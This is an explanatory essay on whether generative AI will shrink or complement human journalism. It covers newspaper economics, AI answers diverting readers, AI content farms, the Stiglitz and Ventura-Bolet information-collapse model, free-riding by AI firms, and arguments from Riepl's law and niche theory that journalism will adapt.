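# Will generative AI displace or complement human journalism?

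## How news is paid for and where generative AI enters

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in reply to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. They run on large language models, which are programs trained to write using very large collections of text, including news articles. These systems can now write articles that look like news, answer questions that people once took to a news site, and do part of a reporter's work. Some economists, publishers and journalists expect human journalism to shrink, while others expect it to adapt, as it did after radio, television and the internet arrived.

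Much of the disagreement is about original reporting, which means finding and verifying facts that are not yet public. For example, a reporter might read through a county's contracts and discover an overpayment. Software can now rewrite the resulting story for another website at almost no cost, but that rewriting is not original reporting.

### The cost of the first copy

Before anyone can read a news story, someone has to sit through the trial, phone the witnesses, check the names and edit the text, and this work costs the same for ten readers as for ten million. Economists call this expense the first-copy cost. *Newspapers and Magazines* (Chandra and Kaiser, 2016), a survey of economic research on print, cites an estimate that first-copy costs make up 40% to 50% of a newspaper's total production costs. *Newspaper economics* (Varian, 2010), by Google's then chief economist, gives a breakdown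 that fits that range. At a typical American paper, it put editorial work at 14% of revenue, promotion at 12%, administration at 9%, and production and distribution at 52%. The first three together make up about 40% of all costs. The newsroom of the *New York Times* alone cost more than $200 million a year in 2008, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Dollars and Dimes*.

After the first copy of a story, each additional print copy costs only paper, ink and delivery, and each online copy costs almost nothing. The internet also removed some of the first-copy cost. The Tow Center's *What We Know About the Business of Digital Journalism* points out that anyone can start a blog without buying a press or borrowing to pay for one. But a reporter still has to spend hours at the trial.

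Reading a story does not use it up, either, which is why *Making News* classes news as a public good. Nieman Lab's *Thinking about the economics of news over coffee* (2009) compares news with coffee, using a promotion at the bakery chain Panera that let customers who bought a coffee add a copy of the *Detroit Free Press* for a penny. Panera could charge for coffee because two people cannot drink the same cup, whereas several people can read the same story and repeat what it said. Copyright protects an article's wording but generally not the facts in it, so a rival who rewrites the article gets the facts without paying to find them.

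A newspaper's first-copy cost does not fall when its audience shrinks, so the paper needs a minimum number of customers to exist, and that minimum has risen. Chandra and Kaiser report that an American city needed about 50,000 inhabitants in 1980 to be reasonably sure of having a daily paper, and about 100,000 in 2000.

### Two sets of customers and one bundle

A newspaper is a two-sided market because it sells content to readers and sells the readers' attention to advertisers, so a loss on one side affects the other. In 2000, American newspapers took in $48.7 billion from advertisers and only $10.5 billion from readers, according to the Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). Advertisers pay more for a larger audience, which gives publishers a reason to keep the cover price low, sometimes lower than the cost of printing one more copy. One of the studies that Chandra and Kaiser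 review found this pattern in German magazines, which made their profits from advertising.

In an invented example, a paper costs 10 million a year to produce and earns 8 million from advertisers and 3 million from readers, for a profit of 1 million. If a quarter of the advertising goes elsewhere, revenue falls to 9 million. Readers' habits and production costs haven't changed, but the paper now loses 1 million a year. The publisher could try to get the missing million from readers, but that means collecting a third more from them, and every reader who cancels makes the remaining advertising worth less. The alternative is to cut production costs. If the newsroom takes 14% of the original revenue, the share Varian reported, it costs about 1.5 million, and taking the whole million out of it would eliminate two-thirds of the reporters and editors. Real publishers spread the cuts more widely,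 but the proportions explain why an advertising slump affects newsrooms so quickly.

Losing readers can also reduce advertising revenue. If a fifth of this paper's original readers leave, it loses 0.6 million in sales and, assuming advertisers pay in proportion to the audience, another 1.6 million in advertising. It saves only some paper and delivery costs.

Newspapers sold local news, national news, sport, weather and classified ads together as a bundle. Bundling earns more when readers want different things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reader would pay 6 for local news and 2 for national news, and a second reader would pay 2 for local and 6 for national. Sold separately, each part earns the most at a price of 6, with one buyer, so the two parts earn 12 in total. Sold together at 8, they attract both readers and earn 16. If a newcomer gives national news away, the publisher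 can charge 6 for local news and keep one reader, or charge 2 and keep both, so it earns at most 6. If local reporting costs 7, revenue from the bundle would cover it but revenue from local news alone would not, even though the two readers together value it at 8.

The newcomer in this example did not cover local news. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) derives the same result in a formal model, in which competition from television over national stories alone weakens a newspaper's incentive to supply local ones. The web weakened the bundle further. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) points out that online outlets can earn advertising money article by article, which makes it less attractive to fund investigations with revenue from entertaining stories. Subscriptions may not make up for this lost funding. Using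 one local newspaper's data, *What Do News Readers Want* found that readers were willing to pay for local reporting, but digital subscriptions did not cover staff costs even in the sections that earned the most.

### What displacement can mean

A new product is a substitute for an existing one if its spread lowers demand for the existing product, and a complement if its spread raises that demand or makes the existing product cheaper or better to produce. The telegraph complemented newspapers because, from the 1840s, it sharply cut the time between an event and its report, which made papers more valuable to more people. Television could in principle have been either, and Angelucci and colleagues stress that the answer may differ between the two sides of the market, since a new medium might send readers to newspapers but take away their advertisers.

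Displacement is a fall in human journalism caused by a new technology. The word is ambiguous because the fall may be in audience, revenue, jobs, the number of outlets or original reporting, and these do not change together.

Between late 2014 and late 2020, the average monthly number of visitors to the websites of the fifty largest American newspapers rose from 8.2 million to 13.9 million, according to the Pew Research Center, while the industry's estimated advertising revenue fell from $22 billion to under $10 billion. Circulation figures depend on which subscribers are counted. Audited weekday circulation fell from 55.8 million in 2000 to 20.9 million in 2022, but the audits largely miss the digital subscribers of the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Including all of them brings the 2022 figure to 43 million. Much of the apparent loss is therefore a move from local papers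 to two national ones, which does not help towns whose local paper has closed.

Newspaper jobs have fallen much faster than the number of newspapers. The Courier-Herald, a newspaper in Washington state, reported from a count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school that the United States lost 39% of its newspapers over two decades and 75% of its newspaper jobs, which fell from 365,460 to 91,500. Those jobs include printers and drivers as well as journalists, so the figure overstates the loss of reporters. Still, a surviving newspaper may have very few reporters. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Northwestern's Local News Initiative, describes the *Southern Illinoisan*, which publishes online every day with three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Counts of outlets don't reflect its decline from a full newsroom.

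Original reporting can hold up even while revenue falls. Norwegian newspapers lost a great deal of income as broadband spread, and in a study that Capozza and colleagues review, local outlets cut costs but shifted towards serious news that other sites were less likely to duplicate. Of the five, original reporting is the hardest to measure and matters most for what the public can know.

### Where generative AI enters

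Generative AI meets this business at four points, and it need not have the same effect at each.

The first is the writing of articles. A language model cuts the cost of turning known facts into readable text and, Capozza and colleagues add, of rewriting one story for many kinds of reader. The extreme case is AI content farms, websites that publish large amounts of machine-written articles with little or no human editing, usually for advertising money. They compete with news organisations for readers and advertisers without paying for any reporting. Copying was common in news well before generative AI. According to an estimate in the same review, less than a third of what French online news media produced in 2013 was original. AI makes copying even cheaper and lets people without a newsroom do it.

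AI also stands between publishers and readers. An AI answer is text that a search engine or chatbot writes in reply to a question, drawing on other people's pages. Google calls the ones in its search results AI Overviews. A referral, which is a visit that comes from a link on another service, brings a publisher immediate advertising income and perhaps a subscriber later. If a reader finds the AI answer sufficient and opens no result, which is called a zero-click search, the publisher gets neither. An AI answer could also complement journalism if it sent people to reporting they would not otherwise have found.

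Newsrooms can use AI to transcribe an interview, translate a court filing or search ten thousand leaked pages for one name, and a reporter who saves a day this way can spend it on reporting. The same software can also replace the person who used to do the transcribing. Whether the newsroom produces more depends on what the publisher does with the savings. Readers' attitudes matter too. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) found that Chicago-area residents distrust AI news, and it cautions publishers against treating AI as an easy way to gather news more cheaply.

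Finally, AI companies use news articles to train models and to supply current facts for answers. Some pay publishers for a licence, and some take articles without paying, using crawlers, which are programs that copy websites automatically. A licence adds a third source of income to the invented paper's 8 million from advertisers and 3 million from readers. Unpaid copying brings in no money and may help to build the product that keeps readers away. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of the top publishers had blocked AI crawlers at some point since mid-2023.

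A single company can hold several of these positions. Google sends readers to news sites, answers their questions itself and sells advertising in competition with publishers, which limits how freely a publisher can bargain with it.

### A decline that came first

Newspapers were losing advertising revenue and journalists long before generative AI. American newspaper advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, according to the Pew Research Center. Almost all of the drop came after 2006, as classified ads moved to free sites such as Craigslist and the 2008 financial crisis reduced other advertising. By 2022 advertising revenue was under $10 billion, an estimate based on the accounts of a few listed companies. Revenue from readers stayed between $10 billion and $12 billion throughout, not adjusted for inflation. Daily papers employed 57,000 full-time journalists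 in 1989 and around 41,000 in 2010, Chandra and Kaiser report. The number of visitors to the fifty largest papers' websites also fell by more than a third between late 2020 and late 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Any explanation of the fall since 2024 has to account for this earlier decline.

Recent newspaper closures have many causes other than AI. The Local News Initiative counts around 5,400 American newspapers left, down 40% since 2004, with 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026. It emphasizes fuel costs, slumping print advertising, owners who retire without finding a buyer, and the price of newsprint, which rose nearly 18% over the past year. It also mentions slower growth in digital income, the only one of these factors that AI might plausibly have affected.

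A newspaper that loses money in 2026 might therefore have lost it even without generative AI. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places or firms exposed to an event with the change in those not yet exposed. If advertising falls by 10% in towns that have just received a new medium and by 6% in similar towns still waiting for it, the estimated effect of the medium is a fall of 4 percentage points, and the other 6 points reflect the existing trend. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

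Television's effect on newspapers was unusually easy to study. American regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, mainly because of engineering difficulties, so Angelucci and colleagues could compare newspapers in towns that got television before the freeze with papers in similar towns that had to wait. Generative AI reached nearly every reader in the rich world at about the same time, which leaves no similar towns without it to compare. Researchers look for smaller differences instead. Publishers blocked AI crawlers at different dates, for example, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* compares those that had blocked them with those that had not yet done so or never did. Total traffic fell after blocking, while the estimate for human visitors alone was negative but imprecise. These results are evidence about the effect of blocking crawlers, but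 they don't show how many readers the same publisher would have had if AI answers did not exist.

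## The case that AI will shrink the production of news

### What publishers and analysts expect

The best-known forecast comes from people who run news organisations. *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers from 51 countries and territories. The 268 who estimated how traffic from search engines would change within three years expected, on average, a fall of 43%. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75%, while a few expected to lose less than 20%.

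The 43% refers to visits from search engines, so the damage would depend on how much a site relies on search. In interviews for the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), an executive at an international subscription-based outlet put search at 25% to 30% of its traffic. An editor at a chain of local papers put Google's share at about 55% for one title and as much as 70% for others. If search traffic fell by 43% and nothing replaced it, the subscription outlet would lose 11% to 13% of its visits. The local title with the 55% share would lose about 24%, or somewhat less because part of its Google traffic comes from news feeds.

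The executives had reasons for their pessimism. Google was putting AI Overviews above about a tenth of American search results and extending them to other countries. Visits from Facebook and X had already fallen by more than 40% in under three years, and visits from Google search had begun to drop. *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) had already reported that 74% of the previous year's sample feared a decline in visits from search. Still, the Institute picked its respondents for their positions, not at random, and publishers who want money from Google have an interest in sounding alarmed. Only 38% of the executives felt confident about journalism's prospects for the year ahead, but 53% felt confident about their own business.

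Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center describe a more extreme outcome, "Journalism Zero", in which the ties between journalism and its audiences are completely severed. They fear it because visits from search and social media are falling and because readers of AI answers may never learn which newsroom found the facts. They do not say when it might happen. They interviewed 34 people between May and October 2024, 24 of them from news organisations and most of the rest from technology companies, and do not claim that this group represents the industry. One executive's company had a five-year plan that allowed for losing 5% to 30% of its search traffic. At another outlet, senior managers told staff to count on no search traffic, although its search traffic was still growing in the summer of 2024.

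Brookings' *Can journalism survive AI?* (2024) predicts that if AI companies are allowed to keep using journalism without paying, they will divert readers and potential subscribers, and publishers will lose the income that pays for reporting. This prediction, too, has no date. Its author had urged legislators in California and Canada to make technology companies pay, so the warning is also an argument for that policy.

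None of these forecasts estimates how much original reporting will disappear. A publisher that loses visits could keep its reporters, or cut other content, such as horoscopes, before it cuts reporting. Estimating the loss of reporting from the loss of visits requires an account of how publishers decide what to produce.

### An investigation that nobody commissions

Suppose a newspaper is considering an investigation into a city's housing authority. Reporting, editing and legal checks would cost 20,000. The editor expects 120,000 visits, each worth 0.20 in advertising, so the story would earn 24,000, a profit of 4,000. If a quarter of those readers got what they wanted from AI answers and didn't open the article, the story would earn only 18,000, which is 2,000 less than it costs. A publisher that needs the investigation to pay for itself would not commission it, and there would be no article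 for the AI to summarise.

AI answers can reduce the production of news even though they make its findings easier to obtain. Suppose an investigation would have reached 120,000 people before AI, and AI answers bring its findings to another 50,000 who would never have opened the newspaper. If the publisher commissions the investigation before noticing that it has lost readers, 170,000 people learn what it found. Once the publisher notices the loss, it doesn't commission the next investigation, so nobody learns what that one would have found.

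With these numbers, the investigation loses money once AI answers divert more than a sixth of its readers. A story with the same cost and 200,000 expected visits would have earned 40,000, and would still earn 30,000 after losing a quarter of them. The argument therefore implies that publishers would first drop stories that barely covered their costs, not that all reporting would stop. A story about a small town's housing authority is more likely to be one of these than a story about the president.

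### The Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics at Columbia University, and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student there, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025). In the model, many small producers, such as newspapers, pay to find things out. Readers get the news free, and advertisers pay producers for the time readers spend with them. Search engines, social media and AI services deliver what the producers found to readers and take a share of the readers' time, λ (lambda). Producers earn money only from the remaining share, 1 − λ.

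Each additional piece of information costs a producer more than the last, since the easy stories come first. A producer therefore keeps reporting until the next story would cost more than it earns. When λ rises, every story earns less and producers stop sooner. If all information is truthful, the amount that they produce is

I = ((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1/(ε − σ))

Here v is the value readers place on new information and c is the general level of costs. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise (ε) and how much more time readers spend when there is more to read (σ). With the values used in the paper's charts, the exponent is 1, so production is proportional to 1 − λ. If the intermediaries' share of reading time rises from 20% to 40%, the producers' share falls from 80% to 60%, and production at first falls by a quarter.

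News also goes out of date, so society's stock of useful information shrinks unless producers keep adding to it. As the stock shrinks, filling the gaps becomes easier and more valuable to readers, which restores some of the lost production. With the same chart values, the stock ends up about a fifth smaller instead of a quarter.

Below a certain level of existing knowledge, the process reverses. Reporters need that knowledge to find anything new, and the less there is, the more each discovery costs. Production then keeps falling until nothing is left, an outcome called information collapse. With the values used in the paper's charts, collapse becomes the only possible outcome once intermediaries take slightly more than half of all reading time. Those values were chosen to draw clear curves, not to fit data, so the threshold is not a forecast. In the model, though, a steady rise in λ could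 do modest damage for years and then suddenly do much more. A large temporary shock could also push the stock of knowledge below the critical level, and it would not recover when the shock ended.

AI's second effect in the model is to help people find and use existing information. This effect alone can raise or lower production, because it makes a reporter's research easier but also spreads an exclusive story to everyone sooner, which reduces the advantage of being first. For example, if society has 100 units of information and a typical person can draw on 40% of them, that person has 40 units. A better search tool that raises the share to 50% at first gives them 50. If production then declines and the stock settles at 70 units, they have 35, fewer than before the tool, but if it settles at 90, they have 45, more than before.

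Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet can be certain only that a rise in λ by itself leaves people worse informed. When λ and efficiency rise together, as they do with AI, the outcome depends on the sizes of the effects, which the paper does not estimate. The economist Wei Li made this criticism in a discussion of the paper (Li 2025), asking for a threshold at which the readers that intermediaries take from producers outweigh any new ones they bring, and for at least rough numbers to show which effects matter most.

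AI's mistakes protect journalism because people who can't trust an answer still open the source, and better answers remove that protection. In *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge*, a newspaper article about their research, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) argue that the danger lies in the period when AI is good enough to draw readers away from news outlets but not yet good enough to replace their reporting.

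### The paradox behind the model

Stiglitz had studied a version of this problem in stock markets decades earlier. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), he and Grossman asked why anyone would pay to research an investment if its price already reflected everything that research could reveal.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some traders pay to learn about an asset's likely return, and the others only watch its price. When the informed traders learn something good, they buy and the price rises, so the others can infer the good news without paying for it. Suppose the research costs 100 and would let a trader earn 150 by buying before the price adjusts. If the price reveals the finding immediately, the trader earns nothing and has spent 100. No one will then pay for research, and the price will contain no information. But that situation cannot last either, because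 a single trader who did the research could make a large profit. They concluded that a market with perfectly informative prices has no stable outcome.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, asset prices also move for reasons unrelated to research, such as random changes in supply, so uninformed traders can't tell exactly what informed traders have learned. This leaves informed traders a profit that just covers the cost of their research. Journalism has similarly relied on its reporting spreading imperfectly. Rivals needed time to rewrite a scoop, friends' summaries left things out, and search results showed only a headline and a line or two. Each gave people a reason to go to the newspaper that had done the work, and a fast, accurate AI answer removes much of that reason.

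The news version is more pessimistic than the stock market version. Ignorance in the stock market is temporary because it makes research profitable again. In the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, information collapse can be permanent because, as knowledge disappears, the cost of finding anything new rises faster than its value. Whether reporting becomes that expensive is an empirical question. A town without a newspaper still has council minutes and court records, so a reporter who arrived there would not have to start from nothing.

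### What the result depends on

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave subscriptions out of their model, citing what they describe as a broad consensus that subscriptions are a limited way to pay for news. This matters because a subscriber who reads an AI answer instead of one article still pays the monthly fee. In the Reuters Institute survey, 76% of commercial publishers named subscriptions and memberships as a main focus for revenue, ahead of any form of advertising. AI answers can still reduce subscriptions by preventing the casual visits that turn readers into subscribers, but that loss is slower and probably smaller.

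The model also leaves out reputation. Its producers gain nothing later from having been accurate, whereas a newspaper may run an unprofitable investigation because it makes people trust, and pay for, everything else it publishes. The paper acknowledges that adding reputation might be important.

The model also assumes that every producer finds something different, but real newsrooms duplicate much of each other's work. If ten outlets cover the same press conference and four of them close, the public loses little. It would lose far more if the same drop in revenue closed the only paper that sends a reporter to a county court. The model treats both cuts alike, so it probably overstates how much knowledge disappears with each lost article.

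The model's remaining assumptions are that AI intermediaries pay news producers nothing and do no reporting of their own. If AI systems learned to find and verify new facts cheaply, human journalism could shrink while the public stayed informed. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think people are still better at investigative work but that their advantage may narrow.

### Cheap articles and the same advertisers

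AI answers take readers away from a newsroom after it has done its work. Machine-written articles can also take readers away, by offering something that looks like news and costs almost nothing. The second half of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model covers this case. Only some readers in the model can tell true information from false, so a producer can earn money from the rest with falsehoods, which are cheaper to make.

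Suppose readers who can tell true articles from false ones value news as much as readers who can't. Then nobody gains by publishing falsehoods if the share of readers who can tell, plus the cost of a false article as a fraction of the cost of a true one, is above 1. For example, if 60% of readers can tell and a false article costs half as much as a true one, the sum is 1.1 and the market stays truthful. If AI cuts the relative cost of falsehood to 35%, the sum drops to 0.95. With the paper's chart values, about a third of new output is then false, and the production of true information falls by about 15%. At a relative cost of 20%, about 86% of new output is false. These figures are too neat to describe any real market, but they show how sharply a modest fall in cost can change the outcome.

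AI content farms mostly rewrite other people's stories and don't have to publish anything false, but the same logic applies to any cheap article that some readers take for reporting. At 0.20 a visit, a machine-written article that costs 1 needs five visits to break even, while the housing investigation needs 100,000. If thousands of such articles add enough advertising space to halve the price of a visit, the cheap article needs ten visits and the investigation needs 200,000.

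Christof Zimmer, chief product officer at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, told the Reuters Institute, "If creating text no longer costs anything, that brings brutal new competition." The Institute's report cites a French journalist, Jean-Marc Manach, who has identified more than 4,000 fake news sites that run on generative AI. It also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, for the claim that "zombie" local sites in the United States now outnumber real ones. These figures count websites, and a site with no visitors takes no advertising from newspapers. Estimating how much this competition costs newspapers would require data on these sites' share of readers and advertising money.

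### Why AI companies might not pay

An AI company that answers questions about the news needs someone to report it. Brookings warns that AI models could also degrade, or even collapse, without new human work to learn from. On this view, the companies have a strong reason to keep newsrooms running. The housing investigation is only 2,000 short, and anyone who wants its findings could make up the difference.

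Several AI companies want the facts, however, and each would prefer the others to pay for them. Suppose four companies would each gain 1,500 from being able to answer questions about the housing authority. Their combined gain of 6,000 is three times the 2,000 shortfall, and if each paid 500, each would be 1,000 better off. But a company that pays nothing while the other three cover the bill is 1,500 better off, provided that it can still get the facts. None of them would pay the whole 2,000 alone to gain 1,500. A company might contribute if it knew that the investigation would otherwise fall through, but in practice its money would go into a newsroom's general budget, and the company could rarely tell which story depended on its contribution.

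A single AI company with the whole market would gain the full 6,000 and would pay. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet likewise note in a footnote that a monopolist would avoid taking so many readers that its sources disappeared, while competing firms might not. They do not work this out formally, because their model treats λ as given rather than chosen by AI companies. Their answer to the main objection is therefore less developed than the rest of the argument.

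To free-ride, an AI company must also be able to get the facts without paying. If publishers could shut it out, it would have to buy access or give worse answers than its rivals, and some companies already buy licences. But shutting it out is difficult because copyright rarely covers facts, so the company can take them from another site's rewrite. A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and Tow Center researchers found in March 2025 that several AI companies' crawlers appeared to be reading sites that had blocked them.

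News may also be worth little to these companies. A former platform employee told the Tow Center that searches for news bring in so little money that their value is "de minimis", too small to matter. That judgement was about search and social media, and another former platform executive thought news would be worth more to AI companies. If it isn't worth more, the four companies in the example might gain 300 each instead of 1,500, and even a fair split would not cover the shortfall.

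Small publishers have the weakest position in bargaining with AI firms. In an interview for Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth* (2026), Ventura-Bolet pointed out that the difference in bargaining power between small publishers and very large AI firms affects the price. A chatbot loses few good answers if one local paper withdraws its stories. The executives in the Reuters Institute survey seem to share this view. A fifth, mainly at upmarket companies, expected substantial income from AI companies, and about half expected a minor contribution. Another fifth expected nothing, and most of these worked for local publishers, public broadcasters or news organisations in smaller countries.

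## The case that journalism will adapt, and the case that only some of it will

Newspapers survived the arrival of radio, television and the web, and people who expect journalism to adapt to AI usually start by citing that record. Few of them deny that AI will take readers and money from some publishers. They expect publishers to find work that AI cannot easily do, and to use AI to lower the cost of doing it.

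### Riepl's law

The best-known statement of the idea is in Riepl (1913), *Das Nachrichtenwesen des Altertums*, a study of how news travelled in the ancient world. Riepl proposed, as a kind of basic law, that once people have adopted a simple way of passing on news and found it useful, no better method ever drives it out completely and for good. The older method survives, but it has to serve other purposes. Riepl gave the spoken message as an example. Writing and then the telegraph replaced it for many uses, and the telephone brought it back for many of them without driving out letters or telegrams. Even smoke signals had a new use by 1910, when they guided the aviator Jorge Chávez over the Alps.

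Meier (2014), in *100 Jahre Riepl'sches Gesetz*, points out that media scholars turned this remark into "Riepl's law" only decades later. Meier notes that cinemas survived television by offering a more intense experience, but that town criers, the telegraph and Minitel, a French online service that predated the web, have disappeared. With such exceptions, the law is a tendency at most.

Riepl's law would not protect reporting even if it held without exception. Riepl was writing about how news is passed on. He treated gathering it as a separate activity, which he thought had barely changed since antiquity, and he did not ask who would pay for it when a new medium took the audience. A newspaper that still appears fits his law, even if it has only a tenth of its reporters left. This has partly happened in the United States, where newspaper jobs have disappeared much faster than newspapers.

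The "other tasks" don't have to involve reporting either. *Evaluating Strategic Approaches to Competitive Displacement* (Mierzejewska, Yim and colleagues, 2017) describes how American radio moved to music, talk and news when television took over drama, comedy and variety shows. A local paper could likewise move to other tasks by dropping its court reporter and filling the space with agency copy and recipes.

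Riepl's law also sets no limit on how much an older medium can lose, which makes it a poor forecast. At the end of the 1990s, Hagen's *Riepls Gesetz im Online-Zeitalter* used a representative German survey to compare people who were online with people who were not. After allowing for social background and interests, Hagen found that going online had changed people's use of newspapers, television and radio very little, and he concluded that the internet was following Riepl's law for the time being. He found small losses for regional subscription newspapers and warned that broadcasters could lose more if people spent longer online. A later Austrian study, Stark and Karmasin's *Österreich*, found growing signs that the daily paper might lose its traditional role as a source of information. Hagen's reading of his data was sensible, but few people were online at the time, and they spent little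 time there. Surveys of chatbot use today may have the same weakness.

### Surviving in a niche

Media researchers use niche theory, borrowed from ecology, to try to predict which older media will lose and which will hold on. In ecology, species that live on the same resources compete until one drives out the other, while species with different needs can share a territory. Dimmick's *Media Competition and Coexistence* applied this to media companies, whose resources are audiences, advertisers and money. The theory's two main measures are overlap, the extent to which two media serve the same needs, and superiority, how much better people think one of them serves those needs. An older medium is in danger when overlap is high and the newer medium is superior.

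Gaskins and Jerit (2012), in *Internet News*, turned both ideas into numbers in an online survey during the 2008 American election campaign. Respondents rated newspapers, television, radio and the internet from 1 (not at all helpful) to 4 (extremely helpful) for three purposes: finding stories on a variety of topics, getting news at any time, and deciding how to vote. For any two media, the overlap measure is

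O = √( Σ (Gᵢ − Gⱼ)² / 3 )

where Gᵢ and Gⱼ are one person's ratings of the two media for the same purpose, and the sum runs over the three purposes. Suppose someone rates the internet 3 for variety, 4 for convenience and 2 for voting, and newspapers 2, 2 and 3. The differences are 1, 2 and −1, their squares add up to 6, and O is the square root of 2, or about 1.4. A score of 0 would mean that this person finds the two equally helpful for everything, and 3 would mean that they could not be more different. Superiority adds up the internet's ratings for the purposes where it beats newspapers, here 3 + 4 = 7 out of a possible 12.

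About 44% of respondents said they read newspapers less since starting to use the internet, almost as many as reported no change. People were replacing newspapers in particular, though Gaskins and Jerit did not yet consider replacement widespread. *Competition Between the Internet and Traditional News Media* (Dimmick, Chen and Li, 2004), an earlier survey of 211 people around Columbus, Ohio, also found the largest losses for television and newspapers. People there tended to give up an older medium when they thought the internet served a need better. But in two samples of students, *Are news media substitutes?* (2011) found that giving up one news medium for another did not depend on how well the two served the same needs.

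Applied to AI, niche theory distinguishes between kinds of content more than between publishers. A chatbot overlaps heavily with a newspaper's recipes, match results and explanations of how a tax works, and it is more convenient. It overlaps very little with courtroom reporting until the newspaper publishes the story and the chatbot can repeat it. In ecology, competing species eat the same food, but AI answers also draw on the newspaper's own work. This is closer to parasitism, which niche theory does little to explain.

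Mierzejewska and colleagues list four ways in which older media have responded to such threats: fighting the new medium through courts and legislators, moving onto it themselves, copying some of its features, and offering what it can't. The hopeful arguments about AI rely mostly on the last.

### Cheaper routine work

AI could free money and time for reporting by making routine newsroom work cheaper. Hermida's *Divergent paths for journalism's future with AI* describes software that takes over journalists' work and software that helps them with it. An example of the first kind is RADAR, a British news agency service that uses an older, non-generative form of AI. Five journalists used it to file more than 400,000 local stories in three years. An example of the second is an Associated Press tool that searches posts on local government websites for news tips, which a reporter then has to follow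 up.

Savings of the second kind could make some stories viable. The housing authority investigation, for example, fell 2,000 short of its cost of 20,000. If software that transcribes interviews and sorts documents cut that cost by a tenth, the newspaper would break even and might commission the story. For any one story, the dispute is whether AI reduces costs by more than it reduces income.

In *Journalism's Creative Destruction Opportunity*, Jamison (2024) argues that falling costs give newspapers a reason to reinvent themselves. Creative destruction is the economists' term for new products and firms growing by destroying old ones. Jamison cites an investment firm's estimate that the cost of writing 1,000 words fell from about $100 to $0.04 in two years. He wants newspapers to train AI on their archives and answer readers' questions directly, and he sees their experience of gathering facts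 as an advantage over other companies. But he also writes that "traditional news journalists are toast", so the opportunity he describes is for the companies and not for most of their employees.

His figures cover only the writing. At $100 per 1,000 words, writing up a 2,000-word investigation costs $200. If the whole investigation costs $20,000, eliminating the writing cost would save 1%. For a rewritten press release, writing is nearly the whole cost. Cheap text therefore helps copying far more than original reporting, so the optimistic argument depends on tools that help reporters find facts.

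In her March 2026 essay *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Fang says she thinks AI tools will make reporting possible that newsrooms could never afford. Her example is *iTromsø*, a Norwegian newspaper with an editorial staff of 25, which used econometric analysis to study whether Airbnb rentals push up house prices and published the uncertainty along with the findings. Fang also expects AI to enlarge the audience. Anyone can download a city's budget, but few people can make sense of it, and an AI system could explain it to each reader at the right level. She calls this the "bull case for journalism", but accepts that the business model behind most journalism is dying. She adds that established firms seldom capture the growth when an information revolution reshapes their market. Journalism could therefore adapt in her sense even if most of today's newspapers closed.

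### Doing what AI cannot copy

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute until 2024, made the most developed argument for distinctiveness that year in *How the news ecosystem might look like in the age of generative AI*. He expected the public to use AI pragmatically, without much affection or trust, as people already use search engines and social media. He expected technology companies to experiment boldly and publishers to make small changes, mainly to cut costs, as they have with earlier digital technologies.

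Nielsen thought this last choice sensible in the short term and dangerous in the long term. Much of the news is already generic, so readers can easily replace one version with another. If every publisher uses AI to produce more of it at a lower cost, each article will be worth even less. Publishers would do better to work out what sets them apart, such as original reporting and sound judgement about conflicting evidence, and use AI to improve that. He expected generative AI to speed up the decline of most publishers' revenue, but thought it might help those that could define what made them different.

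Publishers have taken up the idea. *No Turning Back* (Simon, 2025), a report on a meeting of about 80 British and European media leaders, includes a section on the value of "distinctive journalism". *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* reports that large publishers have begun moving towards richer formats that are harder for AI to reproduce.

New facts, however, do not stay distinctive for long. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) describes a conference where Florent Daudens, whose company builds AI agents for media firms, argued that facts might be a poor bet for publishers because a technology company could get them through a deal with a single news agency. He thought people might want help making sense of events instead. Fang told the same audience that the premium end of the market would sell things like community membership and shared live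 events.

These are plausible ways to save an outlet, but they save less reporting than they seem to. A popular columnist's newsletter is very hard to copy even if it contains no new facts, but once a reporter finds an overpayment in a county's contracts, anyone can repeat the finding in one sentence. If publishers invest in whatever AI cannot copy, some will invest in personality, and someone will still have to pay for original reporting.

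### Slow uptake and trusted names

Slow public uptake would give journalism time to adapt. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Asking a follow-up question was the most common use, mentioned by 42% of weekly users, and it could accompany reading an article as easily as replace it.

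However, the share had been 7% a year earlier, and it was already 17% in the youngest age group. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2025) reported that, in a survey of six countries, the proportion of people who used AI each week to look for information rose from 11% to 24% in a year. Nielsen predicted that AI would spread mostly as companies built it into search engines, browsers and office software that people already used. Someone who reads an AI Overview at the top of a Google search has not chosen to adopt AI, and may not tell a survey that they get news from it. The argument from slow uptake is therefore much weaker for publishers who depend on search than for those whose readers come to them directly.

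A large increase in doubtful content might also make trusted names more valuable. Readers who can't tell whether an article is true can still check who published it and rely on that newspaper's record of accuracy. A field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gives this some support, at least for one respected title.

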